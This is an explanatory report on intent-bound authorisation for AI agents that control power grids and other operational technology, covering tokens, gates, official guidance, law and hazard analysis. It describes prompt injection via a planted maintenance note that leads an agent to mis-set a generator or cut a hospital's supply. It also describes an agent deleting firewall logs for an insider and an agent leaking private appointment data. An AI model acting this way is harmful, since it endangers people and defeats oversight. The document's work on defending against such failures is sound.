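# Intent-bound authorisation for AI agents in critical infrastructure: required assurance, verification, failure handling and liability

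## What intent-bound authorisation is and how a command is checked

Intent-bound authorisation controls what an AI agent may do. An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions. A person or organisation (the *principal*) signs a short-lived record (the *intent token*) of what the agent may do for one declared purpose. The machine-checkable part of the token (the *limits*) specifies, for example, the permitted actions, targets, amounts and times. A program outside the AI model (the *gate*) checks every action the agent proposes against the limits, and allows or refuses it before it takes effect.

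The worked examples for the best-known designs come from share trading, shopping and shared documents. Operators of power grids, plants, telecommunications networks and vehicles have a harder problem. They rely on *operational technology* (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, where a wrong command can cause a blackout or damage a machine, and a refund can't undo that. To make the steps concrete, the example used here is an AI agent that proposes switching and generation changes on a small power network. The agent, the network, its staff and every figure attached to them are invented.

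### Why a valid login does not show that anyone wanted the command

Suppose the shift engineer on the invented network asks the agent to relieve an overloaded line. The agent logs in with valid credentials, its account has permission to operate switches, and it sends a command to open the switch that supplies a hospital. The login identifies the program that sent the command, and the permission shows that it may operate switches, but neither shows that the engineer wanted this switch open at this moment. Mastercard describes the same gap in payments: "Credentials can be valid, but still misaligned with intent."

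The agent may have misread the request. It may also have read a *prompt injection*, which is text that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions and can be planted in, for example, a maintenance note. The underlying pattern is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

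Every check in that story passed. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first patched the system so that a program could choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write to that file without using its own licence.

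An agent in a control room is in the same position as the compiler, because it has standing access to equipment and reads material written by people who have none. For this reason, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, lists critical infrastructure among the fields where fixed credentials are not enough. It proposes granting access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, with approval from a human or a third party where appropriate.

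### What OAuth 2.0 settles and what it leaves open

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the internet standard that most online services already use for delegated access. In its example, a printing service needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner approves the request at an authorisation server, without giving the printing service her password. The server then issues the printing service an *access token*, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime of access. The photo site checks the token and releases the photos.

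OAuth sets which program may access which resource, for how long and with whose approval. The owner can also cut off one program without changing her password, which would disrupt the others. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, still recommends OAuth over newer schemes for people logging in to services within a single organisation. However, OAuth covers only web traffic (HTTP), and many OT controllers take commands over other protocols, so an operator would need an intermediary program to check those commands.

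The larger difficulty is that an agent can take the wrong action without exceeding its scope. A token that lets the invented agent "operate switches" covers the hospital's switch as well as the right one. Goswami (2025), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, traces this to OAuth's assumption that the client program faithfully represents what its user wants. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed program but weak when the program's next call depends on a language model's reasoning. Williams (2026), in *The Intent Token*, goes further and argues that no standard governs what an agent may do at the moment of action.

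*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) extended OAuth because scopes were too coarse for a request such as transferring 45 euros to one named merchant. The extension lets a request carry the exact action, amount, currency and recipient, and the authorisation server and the service enforce those details together. An engineer could describe a switching operation in the same way. However, the extension has no general method for deciding whether one request covers more or less than another. "Write" may include "read" on one service but not on another, and the specification leaves the comparison to each service's designers. This gap matters as soon as one agent passes part of its permission to another.

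### The Williams draft, field by field

Jeffrey Williams's Internet-Draft is the most explicit account of a scheme called "Intent Bound Authorization". An Internet-Draft is a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Revision -02 of Williams's draft dates from September 2026.

Its token is a JSON Web Token, a common format for packing statements into signed text. The table shows the draft's example, an agent that trades shares, alongside a version for the invented power network.

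| Part of the token | What it records | Sample in the draft | Invented network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer, subject, audience | The issuer, the agent, and the gate for which the token is meant | Agent AG-7729-ALPHA, production gate | The network agent, the control-room gate |
| Serial number and times | A unique identifier, time of issue, expiry | Valid for one hour | Valid for one hour |
| Principal | The responsible person or organisation | A named human with a key pair | The shift engineer |
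| Declared intent | The class of action and its scope | Share orders, US equities | Change of output, generator G1 |
| Bounds | Amounts, permitted and prohibited targets, hours | $5 million an order, $50 million in position, trading hours only | 2 MW a command, 5 MW in all |
| Shard | A shorter window inside the token's life | 512 seconds | 512 seconds |
| Level and parent | The scale of the token and the token above it | Agent level, one parent | Agent level, under a token for the whole control room |
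| Enforcement | Cancellation on failure, time target, log address, mode | On, 5 milliseconds, static mode | The same |

Only the class of action and the scope are required in the declared intent. Bounds are optional, so a token that permits changes to G1's output with no ceiling would conform to the draft. An operator of physical equipment would need a local rule requiring bounds. The token also has no field for the reason for the task. Designers in this field use "intent" in several senses.

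The principal creates the signature with a private key, using the standard ES256 algorithm. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the text since. If the agent, or someone steering it, changed 2 MW to 20 MW, the signature would no longer match. This protection depends on keeping the private key where the agent cannot use it.

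The *shard* is the short window within the token's lifetime. It lasts 512 seconds by default (about eight and a half minutes), as in the sample, where the token runs for an hour. The gate must reject an expired token or shard. Williams gives no reason for the 512-second figure and no procedure for renewing a shard while its token is still running. Renewal would seem to need a fresh signature, because the shard is part of the signed text. A short window limits how long a stolen or outdated token stays useful, but a power network can change a great deal in eight minutes, and the window can close halfway through a switching sequence. The draft also has no method for revoking a token early, whereas Tomašev and colleagues want suspicious behaviour to cancel active tokens at once along the whole chain of delegation.

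### From proposal to release or refusal

Now the invented agent proposes to raise generator G1 by 1.5 MW. Williams requires the gate to complete these checks before anything happens:

1. The signature matches the signer's public key.
2. Neither the token nor its shard has expired.
3. The action belongs to the declared class and scope. A command to open a switch would fail here.
4. The parameters lie within the bounds: 1.5 MW is under the 2 MW allowed for one command.
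5. Every earlier grant in the delegation chain is valid.
6. The token's serial number is unique, which stops an attacker from recording an old approval and playing it back.
7. The token fits inside the token one level above it.

The draft leaves unclear whether a token can authorise more than one command. Taken literally, the uniqueness check limits each token to a single command. But the sample has one cap for a single order and another for the total position, and a cap on the total makes sense only if several orders can use the same token. On the invented network, three increases of 2 MW would each stay within the limit for one command but together exceed the 5 MW total. Only a gate that keeps a running total would stop the third increase, and the draft does not describe such a gate.

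The gate blocks only deviations that cross a limit, although Williams presents the scheme as a defence against the confused deputy because the gate detects and blocks "any deviation" from what the principal signed. If the overloaded line needs more output from G1 and a planted note persuades the agent to *lower* G1 by 2 MW, the command passes because its class, target and amount are all within the limits. Hardy's capabilities removed the ambiguity by having the customer hand over the exact file. An attacker who misleads the agent can exploit any choice the token leaves it, so the protection depends on how tight the limits are.

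When an agent delegates, the new token must cover strictly less than the agent's own. If the invented agent passes generator adjustments to a helper, the helper's token might allow 1 MW a command. Williams applies the same rule upwards. An agent's token must fit inside one for its group, and the group's inside one for the whole deployment, with an optional further level for links between organisations. It is easy to compare 1 MW with 2 MW but harder to compare "emergency switching" with "switching for maintenance", and the draft has no rule for the harder case. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in OAuth.

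If any check fails, the gate must cancel the action before it has any market or physical effect. The draft calls this SNAP-BACK, although it prevents the action rather than reversing it. The gate rejects the command without executing any part of it, logs the event and returns an error. The agent may not try again until the principal has authorised a new token. A refusal leaves the equipment as it was, which may or may not be a *safe state*, a condition in which the equipment can remain without causing harm, depending on the equipment and the circumstances at the time.

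The gate logs approvals as well as refusals. Each record contains the token's serial number, the time, the result and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the previous record, so editing an old record breaks its link to the next. Williams also requires a signature, computed before the action runs, over the event's identifier, the agent, the class of action and the time. The compulsory fields don't include the amount or the particular piece of equipment. After an accident, an investigator with only those fields could show that the gate passed a change of output under the engineer's token at 14:05, but not whether the change was 0.5 MW or 2 MW. The investigator also couldn't show that the generator responded, because the record precedes the action. An operator would want to log the full command and the equipment's response too.

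The process described so far is the draft's default mode, in which the limits stay fixed for the session. In an adaptive mode, the principal can sign new limits as work proceeds. In a crisis, the draft requires a "recursive" mode with several rounds of confirmation, so the gate must contain a classifier that recognises a crisis. Williams requires the principal to approve the switch from fixed to recursive mode, and also requires the switch to finish within the time target, which is five milliseconds in the sample. A person cannot approve the switch that quickly, so either the clock must start after the approval or the approval must be automatic, and the draft does not specify which. Because a crisis on a power network requires fast action, this question needs to be resolved before anyone relies on the mode.

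### The draft's standing

The document is one person's proposal. Its intended status is informational, so it would not be a standard even if the IETF published it. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless replaced, and this one expires in March 2027. Williams has a UK patent application pending, filed on 10 February 2026, and anyone planning to build the scheme should consult a lawyer about it.

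In Williams's own tests, a check took 2 to 3 milliseconds, or under 1 millisecond when the gate could reuse stored results. The draft does not specify the hardware or the load. The times cover only the checks on the token, not any calculation of what the command would do to the network.

Williams is more candid in the September revision (-02) than in the June one. In June he wrote that the log satisfied the audit requirements of the EU's AI Act and several other regimes, and that Grok, a chatbot from xAI, had peer-reviewed the work. In September he wrote that the log is intended to support such requirements, that nobody has independently assessed conformance, and that the exchanges with Grok were conversation, not formal review. No independent expert has reviewed the extensions. The draft is therefore useful as a precise description of a mechanism, but it is not a *safety case*, which is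 a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The DeepMind and Mastercard designs

Tomašev and colleagues sketch a "delegation capability token", in which an agent that hands on a task wraps its credentials for a resource in cryptographic restrictions, such as read-only access to one project folder. The sketch builds on existing formats such as macaroons, which are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. If *A* is the set of actions the original token allows and each later holder adds a restriction *C*, the last holder may do only what lies in *A* ∩ *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ, which can never be larger than *A*. This limit follows from how the token is built, whereas Williams's gate has to compare one token's scope with another's. Williams calls the two designs complementary, with DeepMind's governing delegation and the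 intent token governing action, but a service would also check a capability token's restrictions at the moment of use, so the distinction is slight. The designs differ mainly in how far they have been developed. Tomašev and colleagues offer the token as one illustration among several and say they are not making a definitive proposal, and *AIP* noted in March 2026 that it had no shipped protocol or reference implementation.

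Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is further along and puts more emphasis on evidence for settling disputes. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase. When the customer is present, the record confirms that the customer approved the basket. When the agent buys alone, the merchant can use the record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. Each party sees only the details it needs, and all of them can use the record in a dispute. Mastercard has published a first implementation and the specification, *Verifiable Intent*, which is still a draft (version 0.1). The emphasis on evidence suits payments, where a bank can return the money. A grid operator needs that evidence too, but it has a greater need to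 refuse an unauthorised command before it is carried out.

Other designs share the same core idea. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds a delegation token, signed by the user, to OpenID Connect, an existing login standard. Goswami also uses the name "intent token", but for a token that an authorisation server issues after checking a fingerprint of the agent's instructions, tools and settings, so that a modified agent cannot obtain it. Goswami has a separate patent application. A June 2026 draft on the IETF site builds on the OAuth extension of Lodderstedt and colleagues and has the receiving system verify the approval again before it acts. Haberkamp proposes a protocol in which no derived token can exceed its parent's scope. From here on, "intent-bound authorisation" refers to all of these designs, not only the Williams draft.

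### What a valid token proves

A valid token proves that someone with the signing key approved these limits for this agent and this period, and that nobody has changed them since. To enforce those limits on the equipment, the system also needs *complete mediation*, which means that no action can reach the equipment without passing the gate. Its *trusted components*, the parts that enforcement depends on, must also work correctly. These include at least the store that holds the signing key, the gate, the gate's clock and its record of used serial numbers.

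The token does not prove that the action is safe or wise. Suppose the engineer on the invented network signs at 14:00, a storm disconnects a neighbouring line at 14:03, and the agent proposes its extra 1.5 MW from G1 at 14:05. Every check passes, and the added power overloads the remaining line. The agent's command was a *hazardous proposal*, an action that would cause harm if carried out. The gate let it through, which is an *unsafe release*, even though every component worked as designed. The opposite error is a *false refusal*, in which the gate blocks a safe and wanted action. This would happen if the network needed 2.5 MW to maintain supply but the limit was 2 MW.

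Designers of payment systems have run into the same problem. In *Verifiable Intent*, a proposed extension to Mastercard's format, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) point out that the format's existing limits describe the purchase (what, by whom, for how much) but not the conditions in which it happens, such as whether the trading venue is open. They propose adding limits on those conditions. On a power network, these would include which lines are in service and how heavily loaded they are, and the gate would need trustworthy measurements of both. Even then, the signature would verify if the engineer had signed the wrong limits at 14:00.

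## Which rules and official guidance already apply

None of the laws, standards or official guidance described below requires intent-bound authorisation by name. Binding law, such as the EU's AI Act and the rules of sector regulators, governs who may run the equipment and how an operator must justify a new control system, but most of it contains little about AI agents. Official guidance covers AI agents directly but is voluntary. An operator who departs from it should still record why, because an investigator is likely to ask after an accident.

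### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the guidance closest to the case of an agent in a control room. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries. It covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents. Under its disclaimer, every recommendation is voluntary and existing legal duties do not change.

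The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, and they hold humans responsible for it. On the invented network, at least the relays that disconnect a dangerously overloaded line must therefore work without the agent.

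It is less clear whether the agent's ordinary commands count as safety decisions, because the agencies do not define the term. Opening a switch to relieve a line is routine work, but it becomes a safety matter if the switch supplies a hospital. An operator would have to sort the agent's possible actions into routine and safety-related ones before signing any token. The agencies also say that predictive models typically run close to the equipment, while language models typically run on business networks, sometimes using data exported from the plant. A language-model agent that sends commands to switches is therefore well outside the usual pattern.

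CISA and its partners say that an AI's recommendations can go through the operator's existing process for approving changes. They urge caution when AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They advise operators to limit such control unless a human is in the loop, and to define when a person must step in, based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the state of the equipment. Staff also need to keep the skills to run the plant by hand and to check the AI's output against other instruments.

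The guidance covers network design in more detail than privileges. The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, with no standing connection back in. This works for an agent that only advises, but one that issues commands needs a path in. The agencies want any new path to run through the operator's existing protected entry points, which would be the natural place for the gate. They also recommend that contracts with equipment vendors let the operator control whether AI features are on or off.

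Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. An intent token helps because it names the agent and the principal separately. When the AI fails or its performance drops below a set threshold, the plant should revert to conventional automation or manual control. The operator's safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass the AI. Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment, move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only then reach the live plant.

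CISA and its partners illustrate monitoring with a system that has read-only access, predicts when equipment will need maintenance and produces recommendations. They give no worked example of an agent that sends commands, and their guidance contains warnings but no procedure for operators who want an agent to act on equipment. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure.

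### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) provides much of the missing detail on privileges and approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December guidance for governance in OT.

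The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Switching operations on a live power network are hard to describe as low-risk, so an operator who lets an agent carry them out is going against this advice, however good the authorisation token is. Using an agent to draft a switching plan for the shift engineer to check and carry out is much easier to defend.

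Even so, most of the guidance is about controls on powerful agents, and the agencies note that agents already operate across critical infrastructure. An operator who uses agents for more than low-risk tasks can treat those controls as a minimum.

One of their scenarios follows the same pattern as Hardy's compiler. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. A token limited to installing patches would have let the gate block the log deletion, provided the gate could distinguish it from installing a patch.

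ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several controls that together resemble an intent token and a gate:

- cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, and integrity checks on the definition of the task and its constraints
- a fresh cryptographic proof of the agent's identity before every privileged call
- a central service that decides on each request at the time it is made
- expiry times and a recorded chain of grants whenever an agent delegates
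- a ban on agents changing their own privileges

The agencies advise checking each request because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only at start-up. A gate that checks every command against a token satisfies this advice, even though the token may be an hour old. The agencies also recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts, and flagging differences between its stated plans and its actions. They do not ask for one signed record that ties permission to a declared purpose.

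The advice on approval is more specific than it was in December. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should rate each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then decide which actions need human approval. An agent should not carry out a high-impact action without prior approval. The agencies suggest having several agents agree on an action when the stakes are moderate, and having a human agree as well when they are high.

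Their examples of high-impact actions are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records, so an OT operator will have to draw up a separate list. An action's reversibility rating should depend on its consequences, not on how easily someone can undo the command. An engineer can close a switch again within seconds, but a patient on a ventilator may already have come to harm when the power is cut.

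It is also unclear from the guidance whether signing a token counts as prior approval. If the engineer signs a token for one operation on one named switch, she has approved that action in the ordinary sense. But a token that allows the agent to change G1's output by up to 5 MW for an hour approves a range of actions, and she may not know which one the agent will choose. The cautious course is to require separate approval for each high-impact command and use broader tokens only for other commands.

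ASD's ACSC and its partners want logs to record the agent's tool calls, privilege changes, decisions, actions and internal reasoning. The agent should have no write access to these logs, and any request to delete them should wait for human approval. The agencies accept that the logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes it harder to find what matters.

Deployment should start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and then widen the agent's access and autonomy in stages. If the agent fails, the operator should reduce its autonomy. Neither set of guidance gives a failure rate that an agent must meet before moving up a stage, whereas functional-safety standards set such rates for conventional equipment through numerical integrity levels.

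Under the May guidance, agents should stop and refer uncertain situations to a human. This default transfers poorly from IT to physical equipment, because an overloaded power line keeps heating while the agent waits. The December advice to hand over to conventional automation or manual control fits a power network better.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a regulator, is working on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. The work has not yet produced a finished guideline. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper's questions are basic, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents and which standards need adapting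 for them.

NIST took comments on the paper until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), head of NIST's digital identity programme, in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"), still lists the project as soliciting comments. NCCoE now plans to release material and review feedback on a rolling basis.

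The most practical advice so far is in NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026 that draws on those comments. It says agents should have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system operating them, and should not borrow a user's login. Credentials should be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only for the service that needs them. The post also warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it, and recommends methods that make a token work only for the party that holds a matching key. An operator should ask for the same protection in an intent token, so that a thief cannot use a stolen one.

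NIST also identifies a weakness in the advice to keep a human in the loop. People who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding users with login prompts until someone accepts one. If the invented agent asked the shift engineer to confirm every half-megawatt adjustment, she might also approve its request to open the hospital's switch without reading it.

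An operator can follow both the joint guidance and the NIST post by requiring individual approval only for the few commands that could do serious harm. For routine work, the post mentions "flight plans", which are courses of action that a person approves in advance. An intent token can serve the same purpose if its limits are tight enough for the engineer to tell what she is approving. The post also points to the OAuth extension of Lodderstedt and colleagues as a way to make permissions more precise.

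All of this concerns identity and access in ordinary enterprises. It would help an operator establish which agent sent a command and on whose authority. The project does not cover the engineering question of whether the network can safely handle the command.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the main binding law written specifically for AI. Annex III of the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Whether an AI agent in these sectors is high-risk under this entry therefore depends on what counts as a safety component.

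Under Article 3, a component qualifies as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Recital 55, which guides interpretation, is narrower. It describes systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. It excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

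These readings can give different answers for the invented agent. A mistaken switching command could endanger hospital patients, which suggests the agent is high-risk under Article 3. But its job is to run the network economically and within its ratings, which is operation rather than protection under the recital's description. Article 6 also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. An agent that drafts plans for an engineer might qualify, but one whose commands take effect directly would be much less likely to. An operator in doubt should plan for high-risk status, because adding the required documentation and oversight later would be expensive.

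Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or puts its own name on it) must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the design, and build in automatic event logs, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can disregard or override its output and stop it in a safe state, and a gate that refuses commands meets only part of this requirement.

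The operator is normally a "deployer" under the Act. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Under Article 25, it becomes the provider if it puts a general-purpose AI system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. This is likely to apply to an operator that builds a control-room agent on a commercial model. When a system causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the provider must notify the authorities within two days of learning of it.

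These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure. For AI built into products covered by EU product-safety law, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act applies to most systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use.

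EU operators already have cybersecurity duties under national laws that implement the NIS 2 Directive of 2022. These include controlling access to their systems and sending the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The duties apply to an agent with access to switches as they do to any other software.

### What sector regulators ask for before automation may act

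**Electricity.** In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that become mandatory when the federal energy regulator approves them. They cover the bulk power system, broadly the transmission network at 100 kilovolts and above, so a small local network like the one in the invented example might fall outside them. Standard PER-003-2, in force since 2019, requires transmission operators to staff their real-time control positions with NERC-certified people. An AI agent can assist the person in such a position but cannot replace them.

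NERC allows automation to act without waiting for a person. Standard PRC-012-2, in force since 2021, covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the network and automatically respond, for example by disconnecting a generator. Before a scheme enters service, its owner must submit the design to the regional reliability coordinator and resolve any reliability problem the coordinator finds. The owner must later analyse each operation and test the scheme periodically.

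This is a useful model for an agent because the review takes place before the automation has any authority. It would be difficult to apply directly because reviewers can examine a fixed response to a predetermined condition, but an agent chooses its response at the time. They could more easily review the limits and the gate, which stay fixed.

**Nuclear power.** Under section 50.54 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, a plant may let only licensed human operators manipulate the controls that directly affect the reactor's power. Other equipment that may affect the power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. A signed token could record that consent, but it would be weaker evidence of knowledge, because the operator may have signed it long before the agent chose its command.

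Section 50.59 requires the owner to get a licence amendment before making any change to the plant that would more than minimally raise the frequency of accidents or the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, so a plant owner should check the current wording before relying on either section.

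The NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts also published non-binding joint principles in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider both how much autonomy an AI system has and what its failure would cause.

**Automated vehicles.** Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for approval of the vehicle rather than each action, because no one can approve every steering movement. Ministers may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with no person controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. They must also set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company then takes responsibility for how the authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the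 second half of 2027.

For self-driving vehicles, the regulator assesses the whole system in advance and names a responsible company, while the passenger chooses only the destination. An intent token could record that destination or restrict the vehicle to certain roads, but it would add almost nothing to the evidence that the vehicle can drive.

### Where an intent token helps

| Requirement | Source | Legal force | Does an intent token help? |
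|---|---|---|---|
| Keep language models out of safety decisions | CISA | Advice | Only by excluding those actions from the limits |
| Keep a human in the loop for active control | CISA | Advice | Partly; it shows who approved the limits, not who approved each command |
| Give the agent its own identity | CISA, NIST | Advice | Yes |
| Use agents only for low-risk tasks | ASD's ACSC | Advice | No; the operator must still choose the task |
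| Authorise each request and make delegations expire | ASD's ACSC | Advice | Yes, directly |
| Obtain human approval before high-impact actions | ASD's ACSC | Advice | Yes, if the token covers one specific command |
| Widen autonomy in stages | ASD's ACSC | Advice | Yes; the operator can loosen the limits at each stage |
| Let overseers override the system and stop it safely | EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 if high-risk | Partly; the gate can refuse commands but cannot make the equipment safe |
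| Log events automatically and keep the logs | EU AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 if high-risk | Yes, if the log includes the full command |
| Control access and report significant incidents | NIS 2 national laws | Binding now | Yes for access, and its records can support a report |
| Staff control positions with certified people | NERC | Binding on the US bulk power system | No |
| Pass a review before an automatic scheme enters service | NERC | Binding on the US bulk power system | Indirectly; reviewers can examine fixed limits |
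| Have a licensed operator at the controls, or consenting | NRC | Binding on US reactors, under revision | It can record consent but cannot replace the operator |
| Show that a vehicle drives safely without supervision | Automated Vehicles Act | Binding in Britain once fully in force | Hardly |

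## Deciding what to delegate and how rarely it may fail

Both sets of joint guidance leave the operator to decide which tasks to give an agent. A sound way to decide is to start with the harm, identify the commands that could cause it, and then decide how much authority the agent may have over each. The operator must also decide how often the gate may let a hazardous proposal through.

### From harm back to the command

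System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for this that engineers already use in aviation and for automated vehicles. Older methods break a system into components and estimate how often each one fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this misses accidents in which no component fails. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software interpreted them as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them.

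An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. On the invented network the losses are deaths, injuries and wrecked equipment, and three hazards are enough to show the method:

- H1: the hospital has no supply.
- H2: a line carries more current than it can bear.
- H3: a line is live while a repair crew is working on it.

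The analyst then draws the controllers, their commands and the measurements they receive. Here the engineer signs the token, the agent proposes a command, the gate releases or refuses it, and the switch moves if the command is released. The analyst next lists the *unsafe control actions*. Leveson and Thomas define a command as unsafe if giving it, or failing to give it, would produce a hazard in a specific context under worst-case conditions. The context matters because a command that was unsafe in every context would not be included in the design. Each entry therefore gives the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard.

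There are four types of error, and Leveson and Thomas say the list is provably complete. The table applies them to the command "open this line" for L7, an invented line that feeds the hospital and has a backup, L8.

| Type | Example on the invented network | Hazard | What the gate can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing command | The agent does not open L7 while L7 is overheating | H2 | Nothing, because no command arrives |
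| Harmful command | The agent opens L7 while it is the hospital's only supply | H1 | Refuse, if it has data on which lines are in service |
| Wrong time or order | The agent opens L7 before it closes L8 | H1 | Refuse, if it has the required order and the state of L8 |
| Wrong duration | The agent ends the outage on L7 while a crew is still at work | H3 | Refuse, if someone has recorded that the crew is there |

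Opening a switch is a single act with no duration, so strictly the fourth type does not apply to it. In such cases, Leveson and Thomas treat the start and the stop as separate commands and ask whether either could come too early or too late. The outage on L7 ends when someone closes the switch, so the analyst has to examine "close this line" as well.

Intent-bound authorisation cannot help when a needed command is never issued, and its gate can add to the problem by wrongly refusing one that is. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown, unless the sensors showed that it was on the ground. The designers had added this check to protect against pilot error. On a very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water, the sensors did not register the landing, and the pilots could not engage the reversers. The aircraft ran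 off the end of the runway.

On L7, relays that work without the agent compensate for the missing command. The analyst still lists the missing command because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the relays might also fail.

Each entry then becomes a constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI systems, derives constraints by inverting the hazards and adds "if-then" constraints on how to respond once a hazard has arisen. On the invented network, the agent must not open L7 unless L8 is closed and able to carry the load. If the hospital loses its supply anyway, the supply must be restored within a stated time. The gate can enforce the first constraint, but a person or automatic equipment must carry out the second.

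In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use this process to derive rules that a program can enforce. In their example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes tells colleagues about the user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease while moving a work meeting. Working back from this loss of privacy, they reach the rule that no email may contain data private to people other than its recipient. They sort such rules into four groups: actions to block, actions that must follow other actions, actions to allow without asking, and actions that the user must confirm. A program independent of the agent would intercept every tool call and apply these rules.

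The rules about what must follow partly address the missing command. An operator could require the agent to confirm the position of L8 after every switching step, and the program could raise an alarm if the confirmation did not come. The program could not supply a missing switching command without authority of its own. Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a formal model by searching every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search found leaks without the rules and none with them, but the researchers have not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. They also accept that safety-critical settings may call for very limited autonomy or no agent.

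An operator might use a language model to help write the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and treats the model, the checks on its output and the on-call engineer as controllers. The hazards include a report issued with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. On the invented network, someone who could edit the description of L7 might cause a dangerous command to be left off the list before the engineer signs any token.

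### Four levels of authority

Once the analyst knows which facts make a command safe or unsafe, the operator can choose a level of authority for that command.

An agent with read-only access cannot move a switch, even if someone plants a note instructing it to, so the operator does not need a gate for its commands. The agent can still summarise alarms, compare measurements and predict faults. Some risk remains because the engineer may act on a wrong summary. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) includes decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety among its examples of safety-related systems.

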